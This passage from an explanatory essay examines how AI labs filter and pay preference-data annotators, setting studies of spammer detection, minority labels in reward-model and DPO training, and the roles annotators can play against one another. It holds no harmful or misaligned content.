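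One study tested three common ways of ranking annotators. The first averages each person's agreement with everyone else. The second, MACE, estimates how often each person gives the right answer, assuming that every question has one. The third, CrowdTruth, scores agreement but allows for ambiguous questions.

On DICES, the first two methods separated spammers from genuine annotators slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they did best at 2% to 4%. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method beat removing nobody. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators. A lab that stops at 5% therefore avoids most of the distortion but keeps most of the spammers, who made up 15% and 19% of these pools.

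The filters failed partly because they look for the wrong behaviour. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. On questions that divide people, someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who clicked at random, all three methods caught them much more easily than the real ones.

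Neither dataset contains pairwise preference labels, and the earlier checks may have misidentified some spammers. But the result is still a reason for labs to be cautious about dismissing the lowest-scoring fifth of their annotators.

Annotators can disagree even when they are all certain, so disagreement is a poor sign of doubt. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds test data for AI evaluators, had three annotators judge each of 150 pairs and rate their own confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain, and 0.270 on the others. The AI judges that filtered the data tended to remove pairs on which people split, but not pairs on which people felt unsure.

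Cleaning preference data can improve the models trained on it. In *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), removing the least reliable 20% to 30% of preference pairs gave the best results on standard measures of model quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a bolder method, which keeps a label if two strong reward models agree with it and reverses it otherwise. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. With one older reward model, the figures were 69% and 57%, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the reward models.

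These results show that many recorded labels are mistakes that a good model can correct, but not what happens to labels from minorities. If the checkers share the majority's view, they will count reversing one of Lina's careful labels as a success. Average model quality can also rise while a small group's preferences disappear from the data.

Ali and colleagues compared different ways of combining conflicting ratings before training. The table gives the resulting fall in their models' toxicity.

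| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating | 22.9 |
| Majority rating | 15.8 |
| First person's rating | 14.6 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 3.9 |

The poor result for unanimous ratings is hard to interpret because raters differed on about 85% of the responses, so this dataset must have been far smaller than the others. Keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. The fairest comparison is between the average and the majority, since both reduce each response to a single rating. The average did better by 7.1 points. One rater's strong objection can change the average even when two others agree and so decide the majority.

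### Why people disagree about safety

Annotators disagree for different reasons, but an agreement score treats every disagreement alike. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fits a short set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compares those rules with ones fitted to the experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle whether such replies were acceptable. In Oesterling and colleagues' examples of all three patterns, the experts had marked the conversation safe.

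Raters also differed by age. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

More training would help the first set of raters, and clearer instructions would help the second. Perhaps the lab should keep the disagreement about the flat Earth in its data. Lowering everyone's pay fixes none of these problems. The fitted rules describe patterns in the labels and can't prove what any rater was thinking, but a lab could use them to decide what to investigate.

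Annotators can also disagree because both responses are acceptable and they have to pick one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each response. The study used 107 prompts on local topics, with three responses and three annotators per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more annotators, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of the prompt's annotators accepted.

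That figure doesn't establish that the discarded responses reflect different cultural views, because the participants accepted 65% of all responses, and doing so at random would have given the same result for about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons do suggest that some of the responses reflect such views. Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An expert with only one date in mind would mark down a careful annotator who chose the other.

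### What training does to the minority labels that remain

Labels that survive the filters may still have little effect on the model. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked a model during DPO training on data containing conflicting opinions. The model increasingly favoured the responses the majority chose. On the minority's comparisons, it continued to favour the response the minority rejected, and this got worse as training went on. *PAFO* (2026) addresses the same problem in reward models, which tend to learn the majority's preferences from mixed data. It trains a copy of the model further on labels from the minority.

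The final ranking of two responses can depend on how often a third appears in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which raising the share of the third from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. A filter that removes many comparisons involving one kind of response could therefore change how the trained model ranks the others.

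Some methods for serving minorities also use agreement to weight labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) compares a minority's labels with the scores of a general reward model. The further the general model scores the response the minority rejected above the one it chose, the more likely the method is to treat the label as noise. This makes sense if most large disagreements are labelling mistakes, but it gives the minority's labels the least weight where the minority differs most from everyone else.

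Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models poorly matched the opinions of several demographic groups on controversial topics. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not solve the problem. Reward models can acquire such biases from many sources, so the study doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from filtering annotators.

### Measuring care without measuring values

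Gold questions can distinguish carelessness from a difference in values only if careful people in every group would give the same answer. High overall agreement doesn't establish this. If 95% of a pool chooses one response, the other 5% may be careless people from all groups, or they may be one small group whose members all answered carefully. The lab should therefore check each group's answers separately before using a question to decide anyone's pay.

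Breaches of explicit instructions make good gold questions. If a user asks for an answer in under 50 words, almost anyone who reads a 200-word answer will see that it fails. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts such cases with choices between practical help and empathy, where either response can be reasonable and people's labels vary more. Such choices make poor gold questions, however confident the lab's experts are.

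Asking annotators the same comparison twice ranks Lina and Marcus correctly. With δ = 0.02, Lina repeats her answer 99% of the time and Marcus repeats his about 75% of the time. But people who follow a fixed shortcut also pass this check. Fleisig and colleagues found that identifiable spammers tend to give fixed answers, which suggests that this problem is common enough to matter. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding test questions with verifiable answers and information such as the time people spend on each task.

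Once the lab has estimated η from gold questions and repeats, it can put expert checks to a different use. Rearranging the agreement formula gives

κ = (2 × agreement rate − 1)/η

For Lina this is 0.2/1 = 0.2, and for Marcus it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The lab now knows that Lina is careful but has different values from the expert, while Marcus is careless but has similar values. It can base pay on η and use κ to see whose values its data reflect. With only 50 expert checks, the standard error of Lina's κ is about 0.14, so these estimates are more useful for groups than for individuals.

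Labs that want to keep paying for agreement could draw their graders from several groups. Suppose there are two groups, and annotators have a κ of 0.6 with graders from their own group and 0.2 with graders from the other. If each group supplies half the graders, careful annotators from both groups agree with the graders 70% of the time, while annotators who read half the comparisons and guess on the rest agree 60% of the time. A pass mark of 65% then separates careful annotators from careless ones.

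Choosing graders in proportion to the population works much less well than choosing equal numbers from each group. With an 80–20 split, careful members of the smaller group agree with the graders 64% of the time, and half-careful members of the larger group agree 63% of the time. Equal numbers cost more, because the graders' average κ with the larger group falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the lab needs about 2.25 times as many checks for the same precision. They also don't help someone who disagrees with most of their own group.

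### Estimating reliability and values together

A statistical model can partly separate disagreement from carelessness using ordinary labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE so that each question has a right answer for each group instead of one for everybody. The model treats an answer as a group's view if members consistently give it and others reject it, and as probable carelessness if one person departs from both their own group and the others.

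They first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, because that was the only data for which they knew everyone's true reliability. They created 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority, and gave each of 500 questions five labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often people answered at random. On average, NUTMEG's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered the minority's answers much better than older methods when the groups often disagreed.

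The method needs more labels per question when the minority is smaller. Five labels per question were enough to recover the answers of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but more than 15 would be necessary for a 10% minority. At $2.00 a label, each question would then cost over $30, whereas a lab might otherwise buy a single label for $2.00. Recruiting more people from the small group would be cheaper than buying more labels from everyone.

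On real ratings of politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's estimates predicted each group's answers better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's estimates or every individual label. On ratings of offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think this is because people disagreed for reasons unrelated to their demographic group. For example, some may object to a swear word in an encouraging remark, while others don't mind.

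The method's main weakness is that it assumes careful members of a group share one answer, so Lina would look careless if she differed from people of her own age, sex and background. Sorting people by their past answers instead of their demographics might help, but Ivey and colleagues haven't tested that. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that methods that fit a reward model to each cluster of annotators face a similar trade-off, because small clusters have too little data and large ones hide differences within them.

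Modelling each person separately doesn't remove the problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators still predicted people with popular opinions better. Having more labels from a person made no significant difference, so a lab can't count on fixing this by collecting more labels from dissenters.

The simplest alternative is to keep the annotators' split in the label. If seven people choose the first response and three the second, the lab trains the reward model on a label of 70% instead of recording a win for the first. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such labels from four public datasets. The lab doesn't have to decide which annotators were wrong, but ten labels cost ten times as much as one, and random clicking still pulls every split toward 50–50. The politeness results suggest that a lab should first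 remove careless labels using a method that doesn't penalise dissent, then keep the disagreement that remains.

### One standard or many

A lab may reasonably reply that it wants annotators to apply its written rules rather than give their own opinions. If the rules forbid detailed instructions for making weapons, an annotator who thinks the rule too strict should still mark the response that breaks it as worse.

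Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. Designers can freely overrule annotators in the first role and remove those who diverge too much, but in the third role, removing people for disagreeing defeats the purpose of asking them.

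OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly gave annotators the first role. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the coin-toss model, a fully careful person needs a κ of at least 0.5 to reach 75%. In work published the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few who did very poor work. These researchers agreed with their annotators 63% of the time, well below OpenAI's 75% threshold, although the tasks differed.

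Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. The last column of the table adds what this implies for pay.

| Question | Whose standard counts, according to Coyne | Pay for agreement with an expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developer's, perhaps informed by customers' tastes | Yes, if the expert speaks for the developer |
| Is this medication dose correct? | The facts | Yes, if the expert has verified the answer |
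| Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | The community's | No |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | The public's, through representatives | No |

The case for a single standard is strongest in the first two rows. Developers have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, and Coyne adds that leaving decisions to them makes clear who is responsible for any harm. On medication, someone who reads carefully and still chooses a dangerous dose has made an error, and the lab should value their labels less. A low κ on such questions reflects a lack of knowledge rather than different values.

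The last two rows are harder because the developer also has an interest in them. A company may prefer a chatbot that never swears, whatever its users think. It can enforce that preference as a house rule, but it shouldn't describe the labels as evidence of what the public finds offensive. Coyne warns that a developer who claims to defer to annotators while keeping control may appear to hand them responsibility that it still has.

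Leaving annotators' labels unchanged also isn't enough to give them authority. Coyne argues that they can speak for the public only if they are a random or representative group, and a pool that formed around a pay rate is usually neither. Majority rule may be a fair way for a representative group to settle a question, but elections don't penalize people for voting for the losing side. A lab that uses majority agreement as a quality score does something close to cutting those voters' pay and removing them from the electoral roll.

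Even when the lab is right to enforce one standard, it should test whether annotators can apply the standard, not whether they like it. Lina's κ might be close to 1 if the lab asks which response follows its written policy, and 0.2 if it asks which one she prefers. If careful annotators still disagree about what the policy requires, as with the chatbot that changed the subject, the lab probably needs to add a sentence to the policy. Otherwise, annotators can learn the expert's unwritten rule only by losing money when their labels differ from the expert's.

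Coyne thinks vague instructions may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low, since some people try to apply company policy while others give their own view. When they built Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoided this by telling annotators to follow their own opinions and not an external scoring guide. A lab that needs both kinds of judgement could ask annotators which response in each pair follows the written rules better and which they would rather receive. It could pay for agreement with an expert on the first question and use only gold questions and repeats to check the second. The extra question should add little to the cost, because annotators have already read both responses.
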